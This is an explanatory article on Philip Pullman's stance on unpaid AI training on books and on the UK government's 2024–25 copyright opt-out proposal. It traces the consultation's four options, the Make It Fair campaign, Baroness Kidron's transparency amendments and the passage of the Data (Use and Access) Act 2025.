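# Philip Pullman and the UK government's AI copyright opt-out proposal, 2024–25

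## The December 2024 proposal and the law it would have changed

Sir Philip Pullman, born in 1946, is an English novelist best known for *His Dark Materials*, a fantasy trilogy published between 1995 and 2000. Novelists earn their living largely by selling permission to use their work. Publishers pay for the right to print and sell a book, and film and television companies pay to adapt it. Authors can charge for these permissions because copyright law lets them refuse.

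In December 2024 the UK's Labour government proposed an exception to that rule. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) would be allowed to copy published works to train their models, without permission or payment, unless the rights holder had already opted out. The government called this opt-out "rights reservation". Pullman later attacked the unpaid use of authors' books for AI training and told the government to change the law.

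The Labour government made the proposal in December 2024, though some accounts date it to 2025 or credit it to the Conservatives. The second mistake is easy to understand, because the previous, Conservative government had consulted on the same subject in 2021. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024) recounts that the Conservative government at first chose a more drastic exception, with no opt-out. Ministers proposed that exception in 2022 but never implemented it, according to *Summary assessment of options*, an annex by the Intellectual Property Office (the government body responsible for copyright).

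### How training copies a book

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of existing writing. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the process stage by stage.

The developer first has to obtain the text, often billions of items. Some is licensed, but much is scraped, meaning copied automatically from the internet, which the developer may do itself or leave to others. Common Crawl, for example, scrapes billions of websites and hosts the results for anyone to use. Books are obtained this way too. The Pile, a well-known combined dataset, included Books3, a collection of pirated books that has since been taken down but still features in American lawsuits. Whatever the source, the developer normally downloads a copy to its own machines.

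Software then cleans the text by removing duplicates and poor-quality material, breaks it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a number. This can involve copying the whole collection again, if only briefly. During training, the model predicts the next word from the start of a sentence, or fills in a word that the software has removed. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in response to the result, though no single book changes them very much.

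Respondents disagreed about whether a trained model contains the works it was trained on. Google told the government that generative models are "not databases" but networks of learned relationships. Others disputed this, and the Publishers Association pointed to evidence of a model reproducing passages of a Harry Potter book word for word. Courts have so far looked at the particular model in each case. A Munich court held that song lyrics in a model's output showed that the model had memorised them. The High Court in London found no evidence that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained the photographs at issue in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a ruling that was under appeal in March 2026. Whether a developer needs permission to train, though, depends mostly on the copying that happens earlier, when the works are downloaded.

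### What the law allowed

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 governs copyright in the United Kingdom. Section 16 gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to copy a work there, and anyone who copies it without the owner's licence infringes. Under section 17, copying includes storing a work electronically and making copies that are "transient" or incidental to some other use. A company that downloads a novel to a server in Manchester has therefore copied it, even if it deletes the file a week later.

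Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts, methods and ideas free for anyone to use, so a reader can learn from a novel how to build suspense and owe the author nothing. A computer has to copy the words before it can analyse them, so whoever runs it needs either the owner's permission or an exception, a rule that lets people use a protected work in a stated way without the owner's consent.

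In 2014 Parliament added a copyright exception for text and data mining (TDM), the copying of large amounts of material so that a computer can analyse it. Under section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person who has lawful access to a work may copy it for "computational analysis", but only if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The researcher must acknowledge the source unless that is impossible in practice. Passing the copy to someone else, or using it for any other purpose, infringes copyright unless the owner agrees. A publisher cannot use a contract to take the exception away. The exception does not cover a company that copies works to build a product for sale, and a university could not rely on it to give the company its research copies.

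Some developers relied instead on section 28A, which permits temporary copies, such as those a web browser makes when it displays a page. The copy must be transient or incidental, be an essential part of a technological process, and have no economic significance of its own. A stored library of training text seems unlikely to meet these conditions, although the government said only that the position was unclear.

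The law in this area was "disputed", as ministers said, but the dispute was narrower than that word suggests. In their consultation paper, the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they accepted that copying works to train a model requires a licence unless an exception applies. The developers' better argument was about geography. Section 16 covers acts done in the United Kingdom, so British novelists had a strong right against copying there, but most of the copying was happening elsewhere. The large AI firms told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States, where they claim the defence of "fair use". In the impact assessment published with the government's 2026 report, also titled *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, officials wrote that they knew of no frontier model training in UK data centres.

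### The consultation

The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued it jointly with the Department for Culture, Media and Sport and the Intellectual Property Office. It contained 47 questions, according to *UK Government published consultation paper on copyright and artificial intelligence* (Wilkins, 2025). Ministers said they had not settled the precise form of any legislation, but would not wait for the courts, which might take years to decide the point. They also noted in a UK government press release, *UK consults on proposals to give creative industries and AI developers clarity*, that attempts to agree a voluntary code of practice had already failed.

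The government set itself three aims. Under "control", rights holders should be able to decide whether AI models use their work, and to license it and seek payment. Under "access", developers should be able to train on large volumes of online material easily and lawfully. Under "transparency", the rules should be clearer and developers should disclose more about which works they had used to train a model. The first two aims conflict, because developers cannot freely use works that owners withhold. The government proposed the opt-out to serve both. Chris Bryant, the creative industries minister, conceded in his statement to the Commons that it depended on a workable technical system for opting out (Bryant, 2024).

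### Four options, applied to one novel

The consultation paper offered four possible regimes, numbered 0 to 3. They would apply, for example, to a UK company that wants to train a commercial language model on an in-copyright novel sold as a paperback and an e-book.

**Option 0** was to leave the law alone. An AI company would still need permission to train on an author's work, because no exception clearly covers the copying, and would have to pay whatever the licence requires. The author keeps this right without doing anything, but enforcing it is harder because developers rarely disclose what they have copied. The UK government's impact assessment cites a survey of artists in which 22% knew that AI developers had trained on their work and 63% were unsure. If the company copies the work in the United States instead, American law determines whether it needs permission. The government rejected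 Option 0, arguing that it would prolong the uncertainty for both sides.

**Option 1** would have strengthened copyright by requiring a licence in all cases. The company would still have to ask the author and pay the agreed price, and the author would only have to decide whether to accept. Firms offering services in the UK could no longer avoid the requirement by training abroad, so a model trained in California on an unlicensed copy of the novel would not comply either. Ministers accepted that this gave creators a clear route to payment, but objected that developers might invest elsewhere or keep their most capable models out of the British market, in which case authors might not gain many more licences.

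**Option 2** was a broad exception covering commercial use, with few or no restrictions. A company could have trained AI on a book without asking permission or paying for the training, and the author would have had no legal means of refusing. The company might still have had to pay for a copy of the book. When officials worked the option out in more detail for the 2026 report, the UK government assumed that a developer would need lawful access to each work, for instance through a purchase or a subscription. Authors and publishers could only have made the text harder to reach, by putting it behind a paywall or blocking the programs that collect web pages. The government said that Option 2 would not meet the needs of rights holders and might be difficult to reconcile with the UK's international obligations.

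**Option 3**, which the government preferred, gives the same permission but lets the owner withdraw it by reserving the rights. If nobody has reserved the rights in the novel, the company can copy it without asking and pays only the ordinary cost of lawful access. If somebody has, the company needs a licence, on terms the owner can refuse, and copying without one would infringe. For the first time, the author or their representative has to act in advance to keep a right that the 1988 Act gives automatically.

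The exception would apply to mining for any purpose, but only where the developer had lawful access to the work and the owner had not reserved their rights. Developers would also have to be more open about the sources of their training material. Ministers promised not to introduce the exception without effective transparency measures and an easy way to opt out.

### The European model

Option 3 closely followed a rule already in force in the European Union, Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2019). The UK, having left the EU, never adopted it. Article 4 requires member states to allow the copying of lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, and lets miners keep the copies for as long as the task requires. The exception does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the rights "in an appropriate manner". For anything publicly available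 online, that means a machine-readable signal, and the directive's preamble lists metadata and a website's terms and conditions as possible signals. In other cases, according to the preamble, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough.

Under that last provision, a notice on a printed novel's copyright page might well count as a declaration, at least for the paperback. The British paper had no equivalent. It proposed standard machine-readable formats for works made available online but did not explain how someone would reserve the rights in a book that existed only on paper. The UK government also acknowledged that the European opt-out had worked unevenly, that it was not always clear what counted as a valid reservation, and that nobody yet knew how much extra licensing had resulted.

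The first practical problem for the novel in the example is the tools for opting out. The most widely used is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not access. More than half of news publishers were already using it to block the main AI crawlers. It works for a whole site and cannot mark a single book, and it cannot separate AI training from other uses the owner may welcome, such as search indexing. The UK government's press release used the example of a photographer posting pictures to her own blog, which is about the easiest case because she controls the site. A novelist does not control the shops, libraries and review sites where the text or parts of it may appear, let alone the sites that host pirated copies.

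The government recognised that a reservation attached to a publisher's e-book would protect that file but not an unmarked copy of the same novel elsewhere on the internet. The paper suggested that it "may be desirable" for a reservation to apply to every copy of a work, which would require developers to look for them, and asked respondents what developers should do. The alternative was a central register, where owners would list each work once and developers would check the list. The company Spawning.AI already ran such a register, but no law required anyone to consult it.

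Writers commonly assign or license their rights to a publisher, so the publisher would often control the opt-out, as the UK government observed. An author who wanted a say would have to negotiate one in the contract, and older contracts may not mention AI training. The paper did offer some protection where several people hold rights in the same work, because a valid reservation by any one of them would exclude the whole work from the exception.

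## What Pullman said and what he signed

Pullman has said little in public about AI training. He signed an open letter on it in July 2023 and discussed it in a BBC interview in October 2025, eight months after the consultation closed. He has defended copyright for much longer, and his 2019 arguments against book pirates help to explain what he told the BBC.

### Piracy and unpaid work

Pullman spent almost nine years as president of the Society of Authors, the trade union for British writers, illustrators and literary translators. Exeter College, Oxford's *Philip Pullman made Society of Authors' new president* (2013) announced in April of that year that he would take over from the crime novelist P. D. James in August. He stepped down in March 2022. The post gave him a platform but little power. The trade magazine The Bookseller called it ambassadorial, and Pullman pointed out that the members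 decided policy through a management committee.

He stepped down because people kept taking his opinions for the society's. During a dispute about the work of the writer Kate Clanchy, critics inside and outside the society pressed him to retract statements he had made. He concluded that he could not speak freely as president, according to the statement printed in Locus' *Pullman Steps Down as SoA President* (2022), though he stayed on the society's council. ChatGPT came out eight months later. Pullman was therefore no longer president when AI training became a public issue, and the society's letters on the subject are not evidence of his views.

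While president he also resigned as patron of the Oxford Literary Festival, which did not pay its speakers. HRreview's *Philip Pullman resigns as Oxford literary festival patron* quoted his complaint that authors "are expected to work for nothing". He later had much the same grievance with AI companies, although the festival dispute had nothing to do with copyright.

In April 2019 the society published an open letter to the business secretary, Greg Clark, about book piracy. Pullman signed it with 32 other writers, including Hilary Mantel, Malorie Blackman and Kazuo Ishiguro. The letter cited research by the Intellectual Property Office that found a sixth of the e-books read online in the UK in 2017 were pirated. The writers warned that piracy would make it even harder for authors to earn a living and could lead to less new writing, The Bookseller reported.

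Pullman's own comments were fiercer. He called copyright law "one of the bastions of civilized living" and said that the "acid rain" of piracy was dissolving it, as quoted in World IP Review's *‘Acid rain’ of online piracy dissolving copyright* (2019). In The Telegraph's *Authors need protection from online pirates, Philip Pullman claims*, he called piracy an "offence against moral justice" and said "any decent Government" should protect authors from it. He also rejected the defence of free downloads as free expression, calling piracy "the very opposite of freedom of speech" because of its effect on creators, in a remark reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Authors In The UK Ask For Government Help Against Ebook Piracy* (2019).

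Before ministers proposed the AI exception, Pullman had also joined more than 2,500 authors in a letter to the *Sunday Times* opposing a different government plan to loosen copyright, Publishers Weekly reported. Publishers often sell separate editions of a book in different parts of the world, and the authors feared that the government would let editions meant for markets outside Europe go on sale in Britain.

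Some of the books used to train AI came from pirate sites. A writer who objected to readers downloading pirated novels would probably also object to a company downloading them in bulk.

### The Authors Guild letter of July 2023

On 18 July 2023 the Authors Guild, the largest professional organisation for writers in the United States, sent an open letter to the heads of AI companies including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Two days later The Guardian (2023) named Pullman as one of its signatories, along with Margaret Atwood and Viet Thanh Nguyen. Nearly 8,000 people had signed by then. The total later passed 15,000, according to the Authors Guild (2023). The Guild's announcement lists about twenty well-known signatories but does not mention Pullman, so the evidence for his signature is the Guardian's report.

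The letter made three demands of the companies:

1. Obtain permission before using copyrighted material in generative AI.
2. Pay writers fairly for past and continuing use of their works.
3. Pay writers fairly for the use of their works in AI output, whether or not the output infringes current law.

The last of these goes well beyond ordinary copyright. A chatbot could write a story about a girl and her talking animal companion in a style close to Pullman's without repeating any of his sentences. Copyright would probably not help him, but the Guild wanted writers to be paid if their books had been used to generate such a story.

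The first demand, that developers get permission before using authors' work, is the most relevant to the British proposal, although the letter came 17 months earlier and was addressed to companies, most of them American. Under Option 3, the opt-out that the government preferred, a developer could treat an author's silence as consent. Anyone who still supported the demand in December 2024 would have had to reject Option 3. Pullman's signature, which he has not publicly withdrawn, is the closest thing on record to a view from him on the opt-out.

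In support of its demands, the Guild argued that training a model is not comparable to reading a book, because a developer copies the text. It said that most of the books in training datasets had come from pirate sources and that a recent Supreme Court ruling, *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, had weakened the companies' claim to fair use. It also feared that machine-written books would flood a market in which writers were already badly paid. In its latest survey, which had more than 5,700 respondents, the median writing income of full-time American authors was $23,330 in 2022. Pullman, whose books have sold in the millions, is not typical of the writers in that survey.

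The Guild was also proposing a collective licence, with one organisation negotiating fees with AI companies and sharing the money among authors. The licence would cover past uses automatically, but future uses only if the author had specifically opted in, which is the reverse of the default in the British proposal. Pullman's signature on the letter did not commit him to that scheme. The Society of Authors said it "fully" supported the letter, but by then he was no longer its president.

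### The BBC interview of October 2025

Pullman made his fullest comments in an interview with the BBC's Katie Razzall, published around 22 October 2025, as the last of his novels about Lyra, the heroine of *His Dark Materials*, was coming out. Parliament had already passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which campaigners had tried to amend to protect copyright, but the government had still not decided what to do about the exception.

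Pullman told Razzall that AI developers could use his work if they paid for it. Authors already have this arrangement with publishers and film companies. He did not say whether payment would be enough without permission. If Parliament let every developer use every book for a fixed fee, for example, authors would be paid but could not refuse. The 2023 letter had asked for both payment and permission.

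Pullman said that taking his work without paying and passing it off as something else was theft. In law, unauthorised copying is normally infringement rather than theft, because the owner still has the original. But he was making a moral accusation, and it rests mostly on the lack of payment, which he could object to even if a model never repeated a line of his. The claim about passing the work off is harder to establish because it depends on how much of a book appears in a model's output, and courts have reached different answers for different models.

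He then described the practice as "immoral but unfortunately not illegal". This conceded more than others on his side did. The Society of Authors' *Protect authors’ livelihoods from the unlicensed use of their work*, an open letter from the spring of 2025, had said there was "no question" that scraping authors' books for AI training was unlawful in the UK. Even the government accepted that such copying needed a licence unless an exception applied. Pullman's remark better fits how little a British novelist could do about a model trained in the United States, but it was too sweeping as a general statement of British law.

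Pullman wanted the government to change the law "at once", whereas many campaigners thought the law was already on their side and wanted ministers to leave it alone and make it enforceable. Ministers had also proposed changing the law, but in the developers' favour. Pullman plainly meant a change in the other direction, but the BBC's report does not quote him on what the new rule should be. Of the government's four options, Option 1, which would require a licence in all cases, is the closest to his remarks.

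The report also quotes nothing from Pullman about the opt-out itself. An opt-out could in principle give him what he asked for, since an author who reserved the rights in a book could then charge for its use. But authors would be paid only if they managed to reserve their rights and developers respected the reservation, so an author who had never heard of the scheme would get nothing. Pullman's rule, that a developer who wants the work must pay for it, also covers authors who don't opt out in time.

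Pullman's brief remarks to the BBC and his earlier comments on piracy together make a strong argument. A company that trains a language model copies whole books on purpose and hopes to make money from the result. Authors live on what people pay to use their work, so a company that pays nothing benefits from that work for free. A court ruling that the copying is lawful would not make this any fairer. It matters little that the author still has the book, because an author whose book is pirated also still has it but loses the payment. The company may also be building a product that competes with the author, whereas a pirate's customer only wants something to read.

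The argument is weakest on price. One novel makes so little difference to a model that a fair fee for it might be tiny. Pullman did not say how much he would want or who would collect it. A collective licence like the Guild's might solve the problem of collection, but somebody would still have to set the fee.

### Writers take things too

An obvious reply to Pullman is that novelists also learn from other people's books, and nobody makes them pay for an influence. He has said much the same himself. On Penguin's podcast, at about the time of the BBC interview, the presenter asked about his dæmon, the animal that embodies a person's soul in his novels. He had said before that his would be a raven, a bird that steals things, and he explained that writers steal. If he found a new way of depicting human character in someone else's book, he would take it. He said there was copyright "on words,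 but not on ideas really".

Pullman was talking about novelists, and AI did not come up. But he drew the same distinction that copyright law does, and it gives him a reasonable answer, which is that a novelist can borrow a technique without copying the book, while a developer has to copy the book to train a model. The developer may reply that the model ends up with patterns much like those a human reader absorbs, and that the copying is only a technical step. That is a serious point about what the model keeps, but it does not explain why the developer shouldn't have to pay for the copy.

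Pullman also attacked big corporations on the podcast. He said he had always been suspicious of them and now blamed them for most of the bad things going on in the world, including the funding of bad politicians and the destruction of the climate. His examples did not include AI companies, so the remarks probably shouldn't be read as a comment on the copyright dispute, though they suggest he would have little sympathy for a large technology firm that wanted to use his books without paying.

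### Which lists carry his name

Pullman's name is missing from the published signatories of four of the big open letters of 2025.

The earliest letter appeared in *The Times* on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed. The 34 names reproduced in The Beatles Bible's *Paul McCartney co-signs letter demanding creative copyright against AI* include the novelists Kazuo Ishiguro, Michael Morpurgo and Jeanette Winterson, but not Pullman. The only Philip listed is the playwright Philip Ridley. That spring the Society of Authors wrote to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, about Meta's alleged use of pirated books. Pullman was not an original signatory, although more than 51,000 people have since added their names online.

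In May more than 400 people and organisations wrote to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. The long list in InPublishing's *The creative industry writes to the Prime Minister* includes theatre directors, furniture designers and the chief executive of Mumsnet, but not Pullman. His name is also missing from a letter to Starmer of 15 September 2025, published by the Association of Online Publishers (AOP (2025)), which accused the government of neglecting creators' human rights.

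None of this shows that Pullman disagreed with the letters, since the organisers may not have approached him, or he may have missed their email. But nobody should quote the letters as if he had written or endorsed them.

It is unconfirmed whether Pullman signed two much larger lists. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of artists had signed the Statement on AI Training, a one-sentence protest against the unlicensed use of creative works. The musicians Björn Ulvaeus, Robert Smith and Thom Yorke got most of the attention. In March 2026, nearly 10,000 authors backed *Don't Steal This Book*, a protest volume that was handed out at the London Book Fair and contains only a list of their names (Euronews, 2026). Lovelace's *Ten thousand authors protest AI theft with publication of empty book* names several dozen backers. Pullman is not among them, but they make up less than one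 per cent of the total.

Pullman is also not known to have commented on Make It Fair, the creative industries' publicity campaign of February 2025, or on the amendments that the crossbench peer Beeban Kidron proposed to the data bill. It is reasonable to infer from shared aims that he sympathised with both. Kidron, for example, wanted developers to disclose which works they had used, which authors would need to know before they could seek payment.

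## The campaign, the Kidron amendments and the ministers' replies

On 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed, daily newspapers across Britain ran the same cover. The News Media Association, the trade body for news publishers, organised it as part of the Make It Fair campaign, with the backing of the Society of Editors. National, regional and local titles took part, and their websites carried a matching display. The cover said the government wanted to let big technology platforms use British creative content "without our permission or payment", according to The Independent's *Stephen Fry, Andrew Lloyd-Webber and Dua Lipa among artists to protest copyright*. The organisers asked readers to contact their MPs. They wanted ministers to uphold existing copyright law and make AI developers more open about what they used.

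The cover message did not mention the opt-out. Under Option 3 a newspaper could still have refused by reserving its rights, so the slogan described only what would happen to owners who did not. The News Media Association's *Make It Fair* reports that 69% of Britons supported the campaign's aim of preventing changes that would let AI firms use creative works without permission or payment. This polling also left out the opt-out, and mentioning it might have changed the result. The association says that 11.2 million people saw the campaign on its first day and that more than a third of them took action, which included sharing a post as well as writing to an MP.

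*The Times* printed a letter from leading artists the same day. The signatories called the proposal "wholly unnecessary and counterproductive" and said it would harm new and young artists most. They wrote that there was "no moral or economic argument for stealing our copyright". More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn, put their names to a silent album. Its track titles, read in order, form the message that the British government must not legalise music theft.

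### Kidron's first clauses

By then Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as a crossbencher (a member of no party), had already found a bill to which she could attach a copyright clause, the Data (Use and Access) Bill. It dealt mainly with other things, such as digital identity checks and a map of underground pipes and cables. At its second reading on 19 November 2024, a month before the consultation opened, she asked why a data bill was "silent on data scraping", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024).

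Kidron brought her own clauses to the Lords on 28 January 2025. They would have required ministers to make regulations. Under the most ambitious clause, any company whose web crawler or general-purpose AI model had links with the UK would have had to comply with UK copyright law, wherever it did the copying. This requirement was close to the government's Option 1, which ministers had declined to adopt.

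UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, the official list of amendments, details the remaining clauses, which dealt with disclosure. Companies would have had to name their crawlers, state the purpose of each and identify who received the material. They would have had to use separate crawlers for search engines and AI training, so that a publisher could block the second without disappearing from search results, which robots.txt could not guarantee. They would also have had to disclose the web addresses they had visited and enough information to identify individual works, with monthly updates. The data protection regulator could have fined a company that broke these disclosure rules, and a copyright owner who suffered as a result could have sued it for damages.

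Peers from every side spoke in support. Lord Cashman, a former actor, said he had just received £1.76 for a performance, and asked the House to vote for the person who might be relying on such a sum. Baroness Butler-Sloss, a retired judge who had tried copyright cases, said she could not remember hearing another debate in which nobody supported the government.

The science minister, Lord Vallance, said he agreed with the aims but that it would be "premature" to legislate before the consultation had finished. In the debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2025), he added that developers do not get all their material from web crawlers and that detailed rules might burden small firms or soon go out of date. He argued that if Britain adopted the strictest copyright law in the world, companies would go on training abroad and might stop offering their models in Britain.

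Kidron replied that applying a law dating from the early eighteenth century could hardly be premature. She also rejected the idea that a consultation with a preferred option was an open one. Her economic argument was less convincing. She compared the £126 billion that the creative industries contribute each year with a forecast gain from AI of up to £47 billion, as though the country would have to give up all of the first sum to get the second, which nobody had shown. But she had good grounds to complain that ministers had chosen a preferred option before seriously assessing the costs. She said the assessment officials had produced consisted of eight bullet points.

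Kidron told the House she expected to lose, but she won by 145 votes to 126. The official result, in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), lists 54 Liberal Democrats, 49 crossbenchers, 22 Conservatives and four Labour peers among her supporters. No Conservative voted against her, although the party's front bench had wanted to wait for the consultation.

### The letter to Starmer

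The government used its large Commons majority to remove the clauses. The law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* recounts that supporters tried and failed to restore them there. Ministers instead offered an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI, both within 12 months of the bill becoming law. The bill then went back to the Lords for "ping-pong", in which the two Houses send it back and forth until they agree on its text.

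More than 400 artists, executives and organisations wrote to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, before the first Lords vote in ping-pong on 12 May. They asked him to accept Kidron's amendments and urged members of both Houses to vote for them. They said they were not against innovation and that AI companies needed creative work as much as energy and computing skills.

Their main economic argument was that disclosure would create a market in licences. At present, a developer that copies a novel without permission can expect that the novelist will never find out. If the developer had to disclose the copying, the novelist could sue, and buying a licence would look cheaper than risking a lawsuit. Campaigners quoted by InPublishing said "you can't enforce the law if you can't see the crime taking place". Lord Black, a Conservative peer and deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, added that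 under the government's timetable, transparency rules would not arrive until the very end of the Parliament, if at all.

Amendment 49B, the new version of the clause, would have required companies to let copyright owners identify each of their works used in an AI model. It applied to any AI service with a significant number of British users, allowed lighter rules for small companies, and gave ministers 12 months to produce draft regulations. Peers passed it by 272 votes to 125, according to The DPO Centre's *House of Lords push back on DUA Bill amendments* (2025).

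In Amendment 49B, however, Kidron gave up the requirement that companies follow British copyright law when they copied works abroad. A novelist could have learned that a company had used her book in California, but she would still have had to sue in an American court. Disclosure would have given her evidence there, and it might have embarrassed the company into paying, but it would not have given her the enforceable British claim that the January clauses were meant to provide. The licensing argument was therefore weaker for the large models trained in the United States.

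Critics thought even this amendment went too far. Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models* quotes Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, as saying it would limit access to data and so defeat the purpose of the bill. A duty to disclose does not itself forbid copying. It would limit access only if developers stopped using works for fear of being sued, and the campaigners more or less hoped they would.

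### Financial privilege

When the amendment reached the Commons on 14 May, Chris Bryant, the minister in charge of the bill there, said that the bill "was never intended to deal with copyright and artificial intelligence at all". That was true of the original text, but a week earlier the Commons had accepted Bryant's own amendment adding copyright and AI to the bill's long title, the formal statement of what it covers (TheyWorkForYou, *House of Commons*, 2025). That change made it hard to argue that the subject did not belong in the bill.

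Bryant's better argument was that Parliament should deal with transparency, technical standards, licensing and enforcement together, because tackling one of them "piecemeal" might produce a rule that did not fit the rest. He also pointed out that the amendment would not help artists immediately, since the regulations might take a year. The Conservatives, who now supported Kidron, found it odd for a minister to object to a law because it needed time to come into force.

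The Commons rejected the amendment, and the only official reason it gave the Lords was that the change "would involve charges on public funds", with no mention of copyright. The Commons was relying on financial privilege, the rule that the elected House alone controls taxation and public spending. Bryant traced the rule to two Commons motions of 1671 and 1678. If a Lords amendment would cost public money, the Speaker, on the clerks' advice, announces that it engages privilege. MPs may waive privilege and accept the amendment. If they reject it, they give privilege as their only reason, and the Lords by convention does not send the same amendment back.

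The cost in this case came from enforcement, because the state would have to pay to make companies comply. Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, said he had not seen privilege used in this way in almost 25 years in the Commons, and suspected the purpose was to stop the Lords trying again. Ministers protested that the Chair decided whether privilege applied. They were right, but the government's majority decided whether to waive it, and Bryant told MPs in the same debate, published by Westminster Brief, that "we would not choose to waive" it.

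### A smaller demand each time

Kidron returned on 19 May with an amendment designed to avoid the problem. Under Amendment 49D, ministers would publish the report they had already promised, then have six months to produce draft regulations on disclosure. The regulations could provide for enforcement but did not have to. She told peers she was accepting the government's own report as the way to decide the rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). The Lords agreed to the amendment.

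On 22 May the Commons rejected the amendment, again citing financial privilege. Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative former culture secretary, said he could not see how an optional power committed the government to spending anything. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was more conciliatory than Bryant had been. He said he regretted naming a preferred option, promised working groups with members from the AI and creative industries, and asked MPs for "a degree of trust" while he prepared a full law.

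But Kyle also complained, in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), that the amendment contained no powers of enforcement. Its text allowed for them but left the details to ministers. Kidron had made enforcement optional because the Commons had rejected compulsory enforcement on grounds of cost. When the bill returned to the Lords on 2 June, she said that ministers had disliked the comprehensive version and then said the next one was not comprehensive enough.

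Kidron asked for much less that day in Amendment 49F. Within three months of publishing its report, the government would have had to give the Commons its view of the scale of copyright infringement and publish a draft bill on transparency. The draft would have had to require companies to disclose which works they had used, how they had obtained them and from whom. Committees in both Houses would then have examined it. A draft bill has no legal force, and the government would not have had to pass it. Just over four months earlier, Kidron had been trying to apply British copyright law to companies anywhere in the world.

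Baroness Jones, the minister handling the bill in the Lords, still said no. She argued that fixing the contents of a draft bill in advance would tell the 11,500 people and organisations who had answered the consultation that their views were irrelevant. Kidron replied that most of them were creators who "would be very happy if the Government acted now". Kidron was probably right about the majority, but a consultation is not decided by majority vote, and the responses from developers and researchers also deserved to be read.

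In January 2024, when Labour was in opposition and Kidron was proposing a copyright amendment to a different bill, Jones had said she hoped for "that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek". Kidron read those words back to her. Jones now offered to publish the report and the impact assessment within nine months instead of 12, to add two topics to the report, and to update Parliament after six months if the work was unfinished. Kidron welcomed the changes but thought them minor. When the Labour peer Lord Liddle suggested that she had already won, she replied that winning would mean getting one of her amendments into the bill, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament.

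Peers passed the draft-bill amendment too, and the Commons rejected it on 3 June. The Commons' stated reasons were that the extra statement was unnecessary and the three-month deadline inappropriate; this time it did not cite financial privilege. According to Westminster Brief, Bryant told MPs that if the bill passed as the government wanted, "not a single word of copyright law will have changed". This fairly corrected people who believed that the bill itself contained the opt-out, but it did not answer Kidron's complaint that authors could not enforce existing law.

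### How the fight ended

On 4 June the Lords insisted on the same amendment. This was riskier, because a bill fails if each House insists on its own position and neither offers an alternative. Kidron promised that this would be her last attempt and that she would accept whatever the Commons decided. In a speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, asked ministers how artists could take anyone to court for royalties if they could not see who was using their work.

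On 10 June Bryant told MPs that the government does not enforce copyright, because the 1988 Act leaves owners to bring their own cases. This made Berkeley's question harder to avoid, since owners need to know whom to sue. Bryant also warned that further delay would endanger the EU's decision on whether personal data could continue to flow freely to Britain, which depended on the bill becoming law. He then added Jones's concessions to the bill. Several MPs doubted that the promised working groups would achieve much. In the debate on Westminster Brief, a select committee chair reminded the House that the last government had tried a working group and the AI companies had walked away.

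Berkeley tabled one more amendment for the Lords' final debate on 11 June. It was in some ways stronger than the one peers had just been defending. It would have written a disclosure duty into the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act without waiting for a report or regulations. Anyone training a model for a service with British users would have had to publish a list of the copyright works used and say how they had obtained them. Licensed works were exempt, so a developer could have avoided disclosure by paying for licences. The text is in UK Parliament's final list of motions. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025) reports that the two Houses agreed the bill that day without the amendment.

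The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025. Its copyright provisions put duties on the government but not on AI companies. Ministers had to publish an economic impact assessment of the options in the consultation and a report on the use of copyright works to develop AI, both by 18 March 2026. The report had to cover and make proposals on transparency, technical measures, access to data, licensing and enforcement, including for AI systems developed abroad. If the two documents were not ready within six months of the Act, ministers had to update Parliament on their progress. The Act did not require them to legislate afterwards.

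Campaigners timed their next protest for the week before that deadline. On 10 March 2026 they handed out *Don't Steal This Book*, the book of authors' names, at the London Book Fair. The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who organised it, said that generative AI "competes with the people whose work it is trained on" and urged the government not to legalise the practice, according to The Guardian's *Thousands of authors publish ‘empty’ book in protest over AI using their work* (2026).

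## The case for an exception, the disputed points and the government's retreat

The best case for an exception starts with the principle that copyright does not protect facts or ideas. A person can take these from a novel without permission, but a computer has to copy the text first. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the UK government explained that data mining exceptions let people use automated tools to extract facts and trends from works they could otherwise study by hand.

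The argument for an exception is strongest when the resulting product does not compete with the people whose work was used to make it. Officials gave the examples of an app that identifies plants and fungi and a service that screens for breast cancer. The identification app does not take sales from photographers. A model that writes fiction is a harder case. Ministers acknowledged that the outputs of generative models "may compete with the very creators they learn from". A human reader may also become a rival novelist, but one person cannot write books as quickly as a model can.

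Supporters also argued that British copyright law restricts small British firms more than the American companies that authors complain about most. A large developer can train in the United States and pay lawyers to defend its claim of fair use, while a British start-up adapting an existing model for a specialist job is more likely to copy works in Britain. The trade body techUK told the UK government that its smaller members struggled to get data at scale. The BioIndustry Association, three-quarters of whose members are small or medium-sized firms, reported similar trouble with datasets.

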